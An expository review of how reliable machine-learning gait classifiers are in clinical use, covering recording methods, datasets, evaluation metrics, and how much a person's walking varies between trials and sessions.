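# Reliability of machine-learning gait classifiers in clinical use when each person's walking varies

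## How gait is recorded and what a classifier does with it

Clinical gait analysis measures a patient's walking to help choose treatment. A gait classifier is a computer program that learns from recordings with known diagnoses and then assigns a new recording to a category, such as healthy or impaired gait, or Parkinson's or Huntington's disease. Researchers have built many of these programs and often report high accuracy, but it is harder to determine whether a clinic could depend on one. People walk differently from one another, and nobody repeats a walk exactly, so a classifier has to distinguish the effects of a disorder from unrelated differences.

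### What clinics use gait analysis for

Much of the clinical literature concerns children with cerebral palsy, a group of movement disorders caused by a brain lesion around the time of birth. *Natural history of gait patterns in untreated children with bilateral cerebral palsy* describes an Ethiopian hospital where clinicians refer every child they are considering for surgery for gait analysis, as well as children with a question about braces or other orthotics. Lévesque‐Jalbert, Turcot and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical gait analysis use in management of children with cerebral palsy*, interviewed 15 professionals and eight caregivers at three centres in Quebec. The professionals used gait analysis after a first screening, mostly in complex cases, to check a clinical impression or to look for alternatives when earlier treatment had failed. Surgeons often correct several muscles and bones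 in one operation, and the recordings help them decide which procedures to include. Adults also have their gait recorded, for example after a stroke or spinal cord injury, or while recovering from a fracture or joint replacement.

Clinicians disagree about whether the measurements help patients. *Can on-line gait training improve clinical practice?*, a trial protocol, cites studies in which children's gait improved when treatment matched the laboratory's recommendations. *Demonstrating the utility of Instrumented Gait Analysis in the treatment of children* disputes the benefit, reporting that three decades of instrumented analysis at its authors' own centre brought no better or more consistent results from major surgery. Neither finding settles the question, because children whose surgeons departed from the recommendations may have differed from the rest to begin with, and the trend at one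 centre has no comparison group. The same question applies to classifiers, since a correct label helps a patient only if someone can use it to make a decision.

### The gait cycle and the ways of recording it

A gait cycle, or stride, runs from the moment one foot touches the floor until the same foot touches it again. The foot is on the ground during stance, roughly the first 60 percent of the cycle at a comfortable pace, and travels forward through the air during swing. Twice in each cycle both feet are on the ground together, and these periods of double support lengthen as a person slows down. Spatiotemporal measures summarise gait in single numbers: walking speed, stride length, cadence (steps per minute) and the duration of each phase. These measures are not independent, since speed, for example, is stride length divided by stride time.

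Laboratories usually record the movement itself, or kinematics, with reflective markers. *Prevalence of Joint Gait Patterns Defined by a Delphi Consensus Study* used records from a Belgian hospital, where 10 to 15 cameras tracked markers on anatomical landmarks while children walked barefoot along a 10-metre walkway. Software then estimated the joint angles in three planes. The result is a set of curves, such as knee bend from 0 to 100 percent of the gait cycle, which clinicians compare with healthy curves and with those from the patient's other leg.

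Markerless systems use computer vision to estimate the same movement from video. In their review *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, Xiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that these systems often track the pelvis poorly and depend heavily on their training data, which limits their use for people with atypical gait. This limitation matters in a clinic, where patients are seen because their gait is atypical.

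Force plates in the floor measure the vertical, forward-backward and sideways parts of the ground reaction force (GRF), the force that the floor exerts on the foot. In healthy walking the vertical force peaks twice, once as the leg takes the body's weight and again as it pushes off. Wearable sensors are somewhat less precise but can be used outside the laboratory. Motion sensors strapped to the body measure acceleration and rotation, and insoles measure pressure under the foot. Xiang and colleagues list signal drift, calibration errors and soft tissue movement among the sources of error. To allow direct comparison, Lavikainen, Vartiainen and colleagues (2024), in *Gait data from 51 healthy participants*, recorded about 60 walks per person with markers, force plates, wearable sensors and video at the same time.

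European laboratories largely agree on which of these data to collect. Armand, Sawacha and colleagues (2024), in *Current practices in clinical gait analysis in Europe*, surveyed 97 of them in 16 countries and found that they differed mostly in staff training, documentation, equipment maintenance and data preprocessing. A different filter setting may matter little to a human reader, but a classifier receives only the processed numbers, so the same walk can produce a different input.

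### From walkway to predicted label

A single gait assessment yields hundreds of variables, and clinicians sometimes interpret them differently. This is the main argument for having a machine do part of the interpretation. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 970 walks by 194 people. One of those walks illustrates the usual steps from recording to label.

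A patient with a knee disorder walks barefoot along a 10-metre walkway at a comfortable pace, and each foot lands on its own force plate. The plates take 2,000 readings per second. An experienced assessor discards invalid attempts, and the patient keeps walking until there are at least five valid ones. A low-pass filter then removes everything in the signal that oscillates faster than 20 times per second, on the assumption that most of it is noise. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. Horsak, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2020) used the same one in *GaitRec, a large-scale ground reaction force dataset of healthy and impaired gait*, and remark that cut-offs vary widely in the literature.

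Software then time-normalises each curve by resampling it to 101 points, one for every percent of stance from 0 to 100. Point 21 therefore always falls at 20 percent of stance, whether the foot was down for 0.6 seconds or 0.9. This lines up the curves of different people but discards how long each contact lasted. Dividing the forces by body weight similarly makes heavy and light patients comparable. Three forces from each foot, at 101 points each, give a row of 606 numbers, with the affected leg first.

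These numbers go into the model. The simplest that Slijepcevic and colleagues used, a linear support vector machine, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{606} w_i x_i + b$$

If impaired gait is the positive class, the classifier labels a gait "impaired" when its score $f(x)$ is above zero. Training finds the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ that best separate the labelled examples. The team also trained two kinds of neural network, which combine the inputs in non-linear ways and output one score per class, scaled so that the scores add up to one. The choice of model hardly mattered, since the only significant difference across six tasks was that one network did about 3 percent worse on one of them.

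In every case the model produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. A clinic that is more concerned about missed cases than false alarms can lower the threshold without changing the model.

Some classifiers take features (summary measures computed beforehand) instead of raw curves. Rhythm can only be measured over many strides in a row, so a single normalised foot contact holds no information about it. Wang, Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, took five-minute walks by 63 people, cut the beginning and end of each, and removed implausible strides, keeping 13,440 of 14,922. They then summarised each person's strides in 37 features: nine average durations, percentages and rates, twelve measures of how much the timing varies, ten of its pattern over time (such as whether a long stride tends to follow a long one) and six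 of the difference between left and right. A third option is to cut a long recording into short windows and classify each one. Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie (2026), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson’s Disease Screening*, used windows of 1.28 seconds, which is little more than one stride.

### Common tasks and public datasets

The easiest task is to tell healthy from impaired gait. Harder tasks are to identify the affected joint or the disease. Slijepcevic and colleagues tested both levels of difficulty on the same recordings. Their models' average accuracy was above 80 percent for separating healthy people from patients, but below 80 percent for telling hip, knee and ankle disorders apart, whether or not a healthy group was included.

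Patient recordings are expensive to collect, so much of the research relies on a few public datasets. GaitRec, published by Horsak and colleagues, comes from one Austrian rehabilitation centre, where patients typically had their gait measured once a week during their stay. Two older datasets are held by PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings. *Gait Dynamics in Neuro-Degenerative Disease* (PhysioNet, 2000) includes patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The second is *Gait in Parkinson's Disease* (Hausdorff, 2008). The newest of the four, *WearGait-PD* (Anderson, Eguren and colleagues, 2026), contains recordings from three sites in the United States that used the same equipment and protocol.

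| Dataset | People | Recordings | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitRec | 2,084 patients (450 hip, 625 knee, 627 ankle, 382 heel bone), 211 healthy | 75,732 walking trials | Two force plates |
| PhysioNet, neurodegenerative disease | 15 Parkinson's, 20 Huntington's, 13 ALS, 16 healthy | 64 walks of five minutes, one per person | Force-sensitive resistors under each foot |
| PhysioNet, Parkinson's disease | 93 patients, 73 healthy | 306 walks, most of about two minutes | Eight force sensors under each foot |
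| WearGait-PD | 100 Parkinson's, 85 without | Ten walking and balance tasks | 13 motion sensors, pressure insoles, pressure-sensing walkway |

### What counts as one case

A gait trial is one recorded walk, made up of strides. The trials from one visit form a session, and a clinic sees many people, each of whom may attend many sessions. Each row in GaitRec has a subject number, a session number and a trial number. Its 75,732 trials come from 2,295 people, an average of 33 each. *Gutenberg Gait Database, a ground reaction force database of level overground walking* (Horst, Slijepcevic and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of 350 healthy people, with up to eight sessions per person and at least eight trials per session, so one volunteer can account for 64 walks.

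Walks by one person resemble each other far more than they resemble a stranger's. After many recordings of the same person, another walk therefore adds very little to what a model can learn about people in general, and a large count of trials or strides can make a study with few people look large. Wang and colleagues had 13,440 strides but treated their sample size as 63.

Farfoura and colleagues describe the PhysioNet Parkinson's collection as 306 subjects, 214 with the disease and 92 without, but these are counts of recordings. *Deep Learning-Based Parkinson’s Disease Classification Using RGB Plantar Pressure Gait Images* gives the correct count for the same files, 306 recordings from 165 people (one of the 73 controls has no recording), and some patients appear seven times. If Farfoura and colleagues split their data as though each recording came from a different person, recordings of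 the same patient could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

What counts as an independent case depends on the claim being tested. The cases are people for a claim about new patients and clinics for a claim about new clinics. GaitRec has many trials but they all come from one clinic, so it supplies only one case for a claim about new clinics. For a claim that one patient has improved, the cases are sessions, because trials from the same session share whatever was unusual about it.

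### How researchers score a classifier

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier labels correctly. It means little unless we know how many people in the group belong to each class. Of the 194 people in Slijepcevic and colleagues' data, 132 were patients, so a program that labels everyone "impaired" would be 68 percent accurate. The team reported this kind of baseline for every task.

Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of patients the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. The program that always outputs "impaired" has a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of zero. Farfoura and colleagues' network reached a sensitivity of 0.913 and a specificity of 0.671, so it flagged about 91 of every 100 patients and 33 of every 100 healthy people. If a clinic applied it to 1,000 people,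 100 of whom had Parkinson's disease, it would flag about 91 patients and 296 others. Fewer than one in four of the people flagged would have the disease.

Both measures change with the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores above a randomly chosen control, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same network had an AUC of 0.916, so a classifier can rank people well and still produce many false alarms at the threshold in use. With more than two diagnoses, researchers commonly compute one AUC for each diagnosis against all the others and average them, as Wang and colleagues did.

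Researchers should calculate all of these figures on cases left out of training. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing so that every case is used as test data once. Slijepcevic and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, trained on eight, used one to monitor training and tested on the last, then rotated the parts until each had been the test set. They kept all of each person's trials in the same part. Wang and colleagues held out one person at a time, which required 63 rounds of training. With either method, the people used for testing come from the same dataset as those used for training.

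### Two meanings of "reliable"

In measurement science, reliability means agreement between repeated measurements. A knee-angle measurement is reliable if two sessions with an unchanged patient give nearly the same curve, and clinicians are reliable readers if they draw the same conclusion from the same recording. In ordinary speech, a reliable tool is one people can depend on. Xiang and colleagues use this broader meaning when they write that opaque models raise concerns about reliability in clinical settings. "Test-retest reliability" is the unambiguous term for agreement between repeats, and "dependable" is a plainer word for the broader meaning.

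A classifier can be consistent without being accurate or, less easily, accurate without being consistent. A program that labels every patient "impaired" gives the same result at every visit, but no clinic could depend on it. A classifier that is right about most people may still give a patient near the threshold different labels on Monday and Thursday. It is not dependable for that patient, whatever its average accuracy.

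## Why people walk differently and no one walks the same way twice

Two gait recordings can differ because they come from different people, because one person walked differently on two occasions, or because the laboratory measured them differently. A classifier receives only the combined effect of these differences, so when a patient's label changes, the clinic needs to know how much recordings vary while the patient's condition stays the same.

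### Differences between people

The human body can move in many more ways than walking requires. *Perceptual-motor styles* (Vidal and Lacquaniti, 2021), a review of individual differences in movement, cites an estimate of 244 independent joint movements in the skeleton. Placing a foot on a stair at a chosen position and angle takes only six. About 630 muscles drive those joints, so countless combinations of muscle force can produce the same step. People of different height, mass and shape are very unlikely to settle on the same combination, and practice then turns each person's combination into a habit. Genes, age and disease add further differences.

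Gait differs with body build and sex even when people walk at the same speed. Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*, recorded 3,414 adults in Israel with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. On a treadmill set to 3 kilometres per hour, women averaged 100.8 steps a minute with a stride of 0.99 metres, while men averaged 94.4 steps with a stride of 1.06 metres. The team's model used the recordings to predict body mass index with a correlation of about 0.9 and age with a correlation of about 0.7. Some of the information about body mass may come from the outline of the body, because the camera's software infers the joints from the visible parts of the body.

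Duncanson, Horst and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, combined force-plate recordings of 740 healthy people from Japan, Germany, Austria and Australia and trained neural networks to recognise individuals. A map of what one network had learned arranged the walks by body mass, sex and height. The team did not divide the forces by body weight, so heavier people would stand out for that reason alone, but the map also separated some groups of people of similar mass by sex or height. It showed no clear pattern by age, and the team suggests that some age effects in earlier studies may be effects of mass, sex and height.

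### Differences within one person

The fastest source of variation is the nervous system. Nerve cells fire irregularly, and small errors arise in planning a movement, carrying it out and sensing the result. Vidal and Lacquaniti point out that even Major League pitchers vary from throw to throw. The nervous system seems to correct the deviations that would spoil the task and tolerate the others. For example, a walker has to correct a step that might catch the toe but can ignore an extra degree of knee bend.

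Other influences last for minutes or hours, so they affect many strides in the same way. Horst, Eekhoff and colleagues (2017), in *Intra-individual gait patterns across different time-scales*, cite experiments in which classifiers recognised fatigue and emotions from a person's gait. Walking speed and footwear alter the forces under the foot, and Duncanson and colleagues found that both greatly affected how well their networks recognised people. Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, can improve a patient's walking for some hours and then wear off before the next dose. Gabet and colleagues note that all the major classes of antidepressants are linked to movement disorders, and their model could partly predict who was taking them.

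### What the measurement adds

Assessors find the landmarks for the markers by touch, so they place the markers slightly differently each time. If the marker on the outside of the knee sits a centimetre too far forward, the software calculates the knee angle about a slightly wrong axis in every walk until someone moves the marker. Force plates need no markers, but Duncanson and colleagues still had to correct or discard walks in which the signal had drifted away from zero or a foot had landed only partly on the plate.

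It helps to separate what affects a single trial from what affects a whole session. For any one measurement, such as the largest knee angle in a stride:

$$y_{st} = \mu + d_s + e_{st}$$

Here $y_{st}$ is the value from trial $t$ of session $s$, $\mu$ is the person's long-run average, $d_s$ is a shift shared by every trial in that session, and $e_{st}$ is the deviation of one trial. Suppose single trials typically deviate by 3 degrees and today's session shift is 2 degrees. If the deviations are independent, averaging nine trials reduces their contribution to 1 degree. The shift remains 2 degrees however many trials the patient completes that day. A misplaced marker and a tired leg both contribute to $d_s$, and we cannot separate their effects using one session.

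### Random noise or structured change

Clinics usually average several walks, which makes sense if each person has a stable pattern and deviates from it randomly. In that case, $d_s$ is negligible unless illness, injury or treatment has changed the patient.

In the 1990s, Jeffrey Hausdorff and colleagues timed successive strides and found long-range correlations. The duration of a stride is related to the durations of strides long before it, and this relation weakens slowly as the strides get further apart. This challenged the assumption that stride durations vary randomly. The correlations depend entirely on the order of the strides, so shuffling the strides would destroy the correlations without changing the average duration or the spread.

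Correlation of this kind makes averages less trustworthy than they look. The average of $n$ independent strides has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of single strides. With long-range correlation, the error shrinks only as

$$\sigma \, n^{H-1}$$

where $H$ lies between 0.5 (no correlation) and 1 and measures how persistent the fluctuations are. If $H$ were 0.8, the average of 100 strides would have an error of $0.4\sigma$ instead of $0.1\sigma$, which is no better than the average of about six independent strides.

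In the title of a 2006 chapter, the movement scientist Karl Newell and colleagues asked whether treating variability as noise is "a default and erroneous proposition". They argue that purely random noise is only a background component, and that most variability reflects a motor system that keeps adapting. Wolfgang Schöllhorn, also a movement scientist, argues that if the body never repeats a movement, drilling one ideal version of it in training or rehabilitation is hard to justify.

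Vidal and Lacquaniti take the middle position that some variability is noise in the nerves and some is useful. They cite an experiment on reaching movements in which people whose attempts varied more at the start learned faster. That is good evidence that variability can help someone learn a new task, but it reveals little about the ordinary walking of adults who learned to walk decades ago.

### Six sessions in one day

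The 2017 study by Horst and colleagues tested the stable-average view directly. Newell and Schöllhorn co-wrote it, so the experiment comes from one side of the dispute. Nine healthy, active adults with an average age of 27 walked barefoot at their own speed, 15 times in each of six sessions. They rested for 10, 30, 10, 90 and 10 minutes between sessions and received no treatment. Nine cameras tracked 34 markers on the lower body, and two force plates recorded one contact of each foot. The participants took 20 practice walks before the first session and five before each later one. They looked at a smiley on the far wall so that they would not aim their steps at the force plates.

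The team then trained a separate classifier for each person. It learned from 89 of that person's 90 walks and predicted which of the six sessions the remaining walk came from, and the team repeated this for every walk. If all six sessions scattered randomly around the same average, the classifier would be right about one time in six. It was right 67.8 percent of the time using ground reaction forces and 86.3 percent using joint angles. A more conventional method, the linear support vector machine, reached 61.0 and 82.3 percent, so the finding does not depend on an unusual algorithm.

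Sessions further apart in time were easier to distinguish. When the classifier chose between only two sessions, where guessing gives 50 percent, its median accuracy with force data rose from 81.1 percent for sessions 10 minutes apart to 97.5 percent for sessions 130 to 150 minutes apart. With joint angles, it rose from 88.9 to 100 percent. The paper describes the longer time scale as "tens-of-hours", but the rest periods add up to only two and a half hours.

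The force result also appeared in a larger group, although the effect was smaller. In *Systematic Comparison of the Influence of Different Data Preprocessing Methods* (2020), Burdack, Horst and colleagues analysed 42 people who had followed the same protocol, including the original nine. They compared 288 ways of preparing and classifying the force data. The best reached an average F1 score of 54.4 percent, where chance was again 16.7 percent. The F1 score combines the share of each session's walks that the classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right. Scores were above chance for all 42 people. With the most successful type of preprocessing, individual averages ranged from about 31 to 64 percent, so some people's gait shifts much more between sessions than others'.

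Burdack and colleagues also found that the shift is easier to detect in whole curves than in the peaks people usually read from them. Classifiers given only the size and timing of the peaks and troughs averaged 27.8 percent, compared with 39.4 percent for those given the full curves. A clinician comparing peak forces from two visits might therefore see little change, while a program given the full curves receives clearly different input.

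### What else could separate the sessions

Horst and colleagues attribute the differences to the walkers and consider measurement error negligible. One assessor handled each participant throughout, and the laboratory stayed the same. However, they do not report whether the markers stayed on during the breaks. If the markers were reattached, each session would have its own error, which a classifier could use to recognise the session.

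The team standardised the joint-angle data within each walk. If they did this curve by curve, it would cancel a constant error, such as a knee that always reads three degrees too bent, but not a change in the curve's shape. The shape changes when the software has the wrong axis for the knee, because some of the bending then appears as sideways movement or rotation, and the amount varies over the stride. Leaving the markers on might not remove these errors completely. The team released the recordings as *A public dataset of overground walking kinetics and lower-body kinematics* (Horst, Eekhoff and colleagues, 2019), and the file names suggest a separate standing calibration for each session, which could introduce small differences.

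The table gives the main classifier's accuracy in two-session comparisons for all five pairs of neighbouring sessions and for three pairs further apart.

| Sessions compared | Rest between them | Accuracy from forces | Accuracy from joint angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 minutes | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| 3 and 4 | 10 minutes | 77.2% | 88.3% |
| 5 and 6 | 10 minutes | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| 2 and 3 | 30 minutes | 79.8% | 93.2% |
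| 4 and 5 | 90 minutes | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 and 3 | 40 minutes | 92.8% | 98.8% |
| 2 and 4 | 40 minutes | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| 1 and 6 | 150 minutes | 97.7% | 100.0% |

The classifier used joint angles to separate the sessions before and after the 90-minute break without error in all nine people. Across the shorter breaks, it confused neighbouring sessions 7 to 16 percent of the time. When it used forces, its accuracy was similar across the long break (84.5 percent) and the first short one (83.6 percent). We would expect this pattern if participants took the markers off for the long break and an assessor put them back on. The pattern doesn't prove that this happened, because joint angles may really change more than forces in 90 minutes, but it is a good reason to trust the joint-angle result less than the force result, despite its higher accuracy.

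The marker problem doesn't affect the force result, but there are other possible explanations for it, including the amount of walking. Neighbouring sessions gave 77 to 85 percent whether the break lasted 10, 30 or 90 minutes, and every other pair gave 87 percent or more. So the number of sessions in between seems to matter more for the forces than the time that passed. People may have been getting used to the laboratory or getting tired.

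Speed is another possible explanation. The group's average rose from 1.50 metres per second in the first session to 1.55 in the fourth and stayed there. Horst and colleagues found no significant difference between sessions and concluded that speed was not responsible. But a test on only nine people often misses real differences, and the effect size they report for speed ($\eta^2$ = 0.169) is large by the usual convention. The group average can also stay the same when one person speeds up and another slows down, while a classifier trained on each person separately can use both changes. Readers can check this in the larger group, because *A public dataset of overground walking kinetics in healthy adult individuals* (Burdack, Horst and colleagues, 2020) gives the speed of every walk. Changes in body weight during the day are a less likely explanation, since dividing the forces by each session's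 weight left the average score at 37.9 percent.

The testing method also limits the conclusion. The team left out one walk at a time, so the training data always included the other 14 walks from the same session. This is a fair test of whether walks from one session resemble each other more than they resemble the other 75, but it cannot show that the classifier learned anything general about the passage of time, because it could have identified a session by any peculiarity. To test for that, researchers would have to repeat the six sessions on several days, train the classifier on some of those days and see whether it could put the sessions of a new day in order.

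Horst and colleagues conclude that deterministic processes predominate in walking, but their results do not require this. Suppose that a person's average pattern moves by a small random amount after each session:

$$d_{s+1} = d_s + u_s$$

where each $u_s$ is an independent random step. Sessions would then be distinguishable, and those further apart would usually be more so, although nothing in the process is deterministic. The experiment does count strongly against the simplest version of the noise view, in which every session of an unchanged person scatters around the same average. The forces that healthy people produce shift within hours, for whatever reason, and more trials in the same session will not average the shift away.

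### Recognising people by their gait

These shifts are small compared with the differences between people. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* (Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019), researchers trained classifiers to identify 57 healthy young adults, each of whom walked barefoot 20 times. Guessing would be right less than 2 percent of the time. A linear support vector machine made no errors in ten-fold cross-validation, either from forces or from the full set of joint angles. Using forces, the larger neural networks were about 97 to 99 percent accurate, and a small one was 88 percent accurate. The researchers had divided the forces by body weight, so the classifiers were not simply identifying people by how much they weighed.

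The features that identified a person differed between participants. The team scored each part of the input by how much it had contributed to the prediction. For one participant, the sideways force early in the stride mattered most, for another it was the vertical force near the end, and for a third it was how far the ankle bent while the foot was in the air. Researchers call such a combination of features an individual gait signature. Because of these signatures, a classifier trained to detect disease can easily learn to recognise people instead, which inflates its accuracy if the same people appear in both the training and test data.

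All 20 walks came from a single session, so the experiment cannot show how long a signature lasts. The classifiers may have relied partly on how the person was walking that day and, for joint angles, on where the markers were placed. The word "unique" also calls for caution because, as Vidal and Lacquaniti observe, nobody can prove that a trait is unique without checking everyone else in the world. *Individuality decoded by running patterns* cites an experiment in which Pataky and colleagues told people apart by the pressure under their feet with over 99 percent accuracy, but it included only 104 people.

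Recognition becomes harder as conditions vary more. Duncanson and colleagues tested their networks on people whose walks were not used in training. The network was given a new walk and one earlier walk from each of 37 people, and had to find the earlier walk by the same person. Accuracy was 100 percent on the Japanese recordings, which came from single barefoot sessions. It was 95 to 98 percent on the Austrian recordings, where people wore their own shoes and walked at three speeds on one day. It was 89 to 96 percent on the Australian recordings, where people returned after 3 to 14 days and about 40 percent of them wore different shoes. The laboratories and populations also differed, so the decline cannot be attributed to time or footwear alone. When the team trained on some datasets and tested on others, accuracy ranged from 52 to 100 percent, and they warn against general claims about individuality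 based on one dataset.

The most direct evidence about longer gaps comes from Gabet and colleagues. Their foundation model, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled recordings and then reused for many purposes, converts movement into a list of numbers called an embedding. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The first and last strides of a person's session had an average similarity of 0.86. For 100 people who returned, the last stride of the first visit and the first stride of the next averaged 0.42. Strides by different people averaged close to zero.

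People still resembled themselves when they returned, but much less closely than they had within one visit, so Gabet and colleagues are only partly right to call these signatures temporally stable. Similarity between embeddings has no natural unit, so the figures do not mean that people kept 42 percent of their gait. The figures also do not show why the similarity fell. People may have aged, changed their health or habits, or stood in a slightly different position. Marker placement cannot be the cause, because the camera needs no markers. The team does not report the interval between visits for these 100 people, but follow-up visits in the cohort take place every two years, so it was probably much longer than the days or weeks between many clinical appointments.

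### Patients may vary more than volunteers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from healthy people, and patients differ more from one another. In *Discovering individual-specific gait signatures from data-driven models of neuromechanical dynamics*, Winner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) recorded seven stroke survivors and five able-bodied people on a treadmill, each at six speeds. They trained a neural network to predict how joint angles would change from moment to moment, then used its internal activity as a signature for each walk. Among the able-bodied, different people's signatures were about three times as far apart as one person's signatures at different speeds. The ratio was four for stroke survivors who walked fairly well and seven for those whose comfortable speed was below 0.4 metres per second.

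Twelve people are too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably, but its direction is plausible because strokes damage different parts of the brain and people compensate in different ways. If a classifier is trained on a few dozen stroke patients, the next patient may therefore walk unlike any of them. The study is less informative about variation within a patient because it measured how each person's gait changed with speed, not how much it would change between two visits at the same speed.

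Variation from stride to stride can itself be a sign of disease. In 1998, Hausdorff and colleagues reported that stride timing varied more in people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease than in healthy controls, and other researchers have linked this variability to the risk of falling. Averaging strides into one curve removes this evidence. The average is also less certain for these patients than for a healthy volunteer with the same number of strides, because their strides vary more.

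## How repeat measurements can change the classifier's answer

A healthy person's gait can shift enough within hours for a program to tell one session from the next. This need not affect a diagnosis, because a classifier could in principle ignore the shift. The classifier's answer changes only if the shift and measurement error together move the patient's score across the threshold. The standard ways of expressing repeat error in a classifier's inputs work equally well for its output, although researchers seldom use them there.

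### Putting a number on repeat error

In *Dual-task gait assessment using n-back testing during self-paced treadmill walking*, Al-Amri, Abdallat and colleagues (2026) measured 23 healthy men twice, about five days apart, on a treadmill that adjusts its speed to the walker. The group's average walking speed hardly changed, from 1.45 metres per second to 1.47, but individual speeds changed more, with some increasing and others decreasing.

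To describe this, researchers split the variance of the measurements (the square of their standard deviation, or SD) into two components. One comes from lasting differences between people and the other from differences between one person's repeated measurements. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share that comes from people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

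The ICC is 1 if everyone repeats their first result exactly and 0 if the first result does not help predict the second. By a common convention, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. The men's walking speed had an ICC of 0.767, so about 23 percent of the variance was error between repeat measurements.

The standard error of measurement (SEM) expresses that error in the units of the measurement. The SD across the men was about 0.16 metres per second, which gives

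$$\text{SEM} = \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{ICC}} = 0.162 \times \sqrt{0.233} = 0.078 \text{ m/s}$$

A comparison of two visits contains two such errors. Their variances add, so the difference between visits has an SD of $\sqrt{2}$ times the SEM, and 95 percent of normally distributed errors fall within 1.96 SDs of zero. The minimal detectable change (MDC) is therefore

$$\text{MDC}_{95} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times \text{SEM} = 0.217 \text{ m/s}$$

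If one of these men walks at 1.45 metres per second this week and 1.30 next week, the difference is within repeat error. Caronni, Picardi and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal detectable change of gait and balance measures in older neurological patients*, followed 109 patients through a typical stay of five weeks in a rehabilitation hospital, and their average speed rose by 0.16 metres per second. The treadmill figure is a demanding standard, because a patient who improved by exactly that average would not have shown a detectable change.

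The ICC depends on how much the people in the group differ from one another, which makes it easy to misread. If the SEM stays at 0.078 but the group also includes frail people, so that the SD rises from 0.16 to 0.30, the ICC rises to 0.93 even though no one's walking has become more repeatable. *Machine Learning and Statistical Analyses of Sensor Data Reveal Variability* (Khalil, Shulman and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in the Timed Up and Go test, in which a patient stands up from a chair, walks eight feet, turns, comes back and sits down. Patients with severe Parkinson's disease had the highest ICC of any group for total time, even though they changed most between their two attempts, because they differed from one another by much more. The SEM and MDC are safer to use for decisions about one patient.

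All three numbers also depend on how far apart the repeats are. In *Effects of metronome walking on long-term attractor divergence and correlation structure* (Piergiovanni and Terrier, 2024), 60 older adults repeated a 200-metre walk within one session. The minimal detectable change (MDC) in speed was 0.078 metres per second, about a third of the treadmill figure. The people and equipment also differed, so the shorter gap is only part of the reason. An MDC from one session leaves out everything that changes between days, so a clinic shouldn't use it to compare visits.

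### Which measurements repeat well

Measured joint angles vary more across two visits than within one. For *The inter-trial and inter-session reliability of Theia3D-derived markerless gait analysis* (2025), Augustine, Foster and colleagues filmed 22 healthy adults with eight video cameras on two days, about six days apart. A joint angle typically varied by 1.3 degrees between trials in the same session, and by 1.9 to 2.0 degrees when both sessions were included. Independent variances add, so the change of session contributed at least $\sqrt{1.9^2 - 1.3^2} \approx 1.4$ degrees, about as much as the variation between trials.

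This system has no markers that could be placed differently between sessions, but it has other errors. The software estimates the length of each body segment from the video, and for people in tight clothing its estimate of the thigh differed by an average of 29 millimetres between sessions. This is measurement error, since an adult's thigh doesn't change length by that much in a week. When people also switched between tight and loose clothing, the variation in joint angles rose to about 2.4 degrees. Gait researchers often treat errors below 2 degrees as acceptable and errors of 2 to 5 degrees as reasonable, but those ranges assume that a person will read the curves and allow for the error, which a program with a fixed threshold does not do.

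Simpler equipment can still measure some aspects of gait repeatably. Weber, Schoenwether and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of single and multiple camera-based pose estimation methods*, filmed 33 healthy young adults with a single iPad on four visits, two weeks apart. In ordinary walking, speed had an ICC of 0.792 and an MDC of 0.150 metres per second, but the duration of the swing phase had an ICC of only 0.499. The iPad took 30 frames a second, so consecutive frames were 33 milliseconds apart. A swing lasts less than 400 milliseconds, so an error of one frame at each end is a much larger share of a swing than of a whole stride.

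Repeatability also depends on the software that turns a signal into measurements. *Lumbar Acceleration Gait Estimation* compares two versions of an algorithm for a sensor worn on the lower back. For steps per minute in slow walking, the ICC between two visits was 0.58 with the older version and 0.83 with the newer one. For stride time in fast walking, it fell from 0.87 to 0.71 with the newer version, largely because of one outlier, probably from a badly aligned sensor. Updating the software may therefore change how repeatable the classifier's inputs are, even if patients walk the same way.

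Measures of variability tend to be the least reliable. Al-Amri's team took 100 consecutive strides from each session and calculated each measure's average and its variation from stride to stride. The table gives the ICCs for walking without a second task.

| Measure | ICC of the average | ICC of the variability |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per minute | 0.902 | 0.688 |
| Stride time | 0.897 | 0.276 |
| Stance time | 0.875 | 0.218 |
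| Step width | 0.852 | 0.834 |
| Step length | 0.786 | 0.427 |
| Walking speed | 0.767 | 0.613 |

*Reliability of Gait Analysis Using ORPHE ANALYTICS* reports a similar contrast between speed and stride variability in patients with type 2 diabetes. Over ten-metre walks, which contain only a handful of strides, speed had an ICC above 0.96, while stride variability had an ICC of 0.14 for one examiner and 0.26 for the other.

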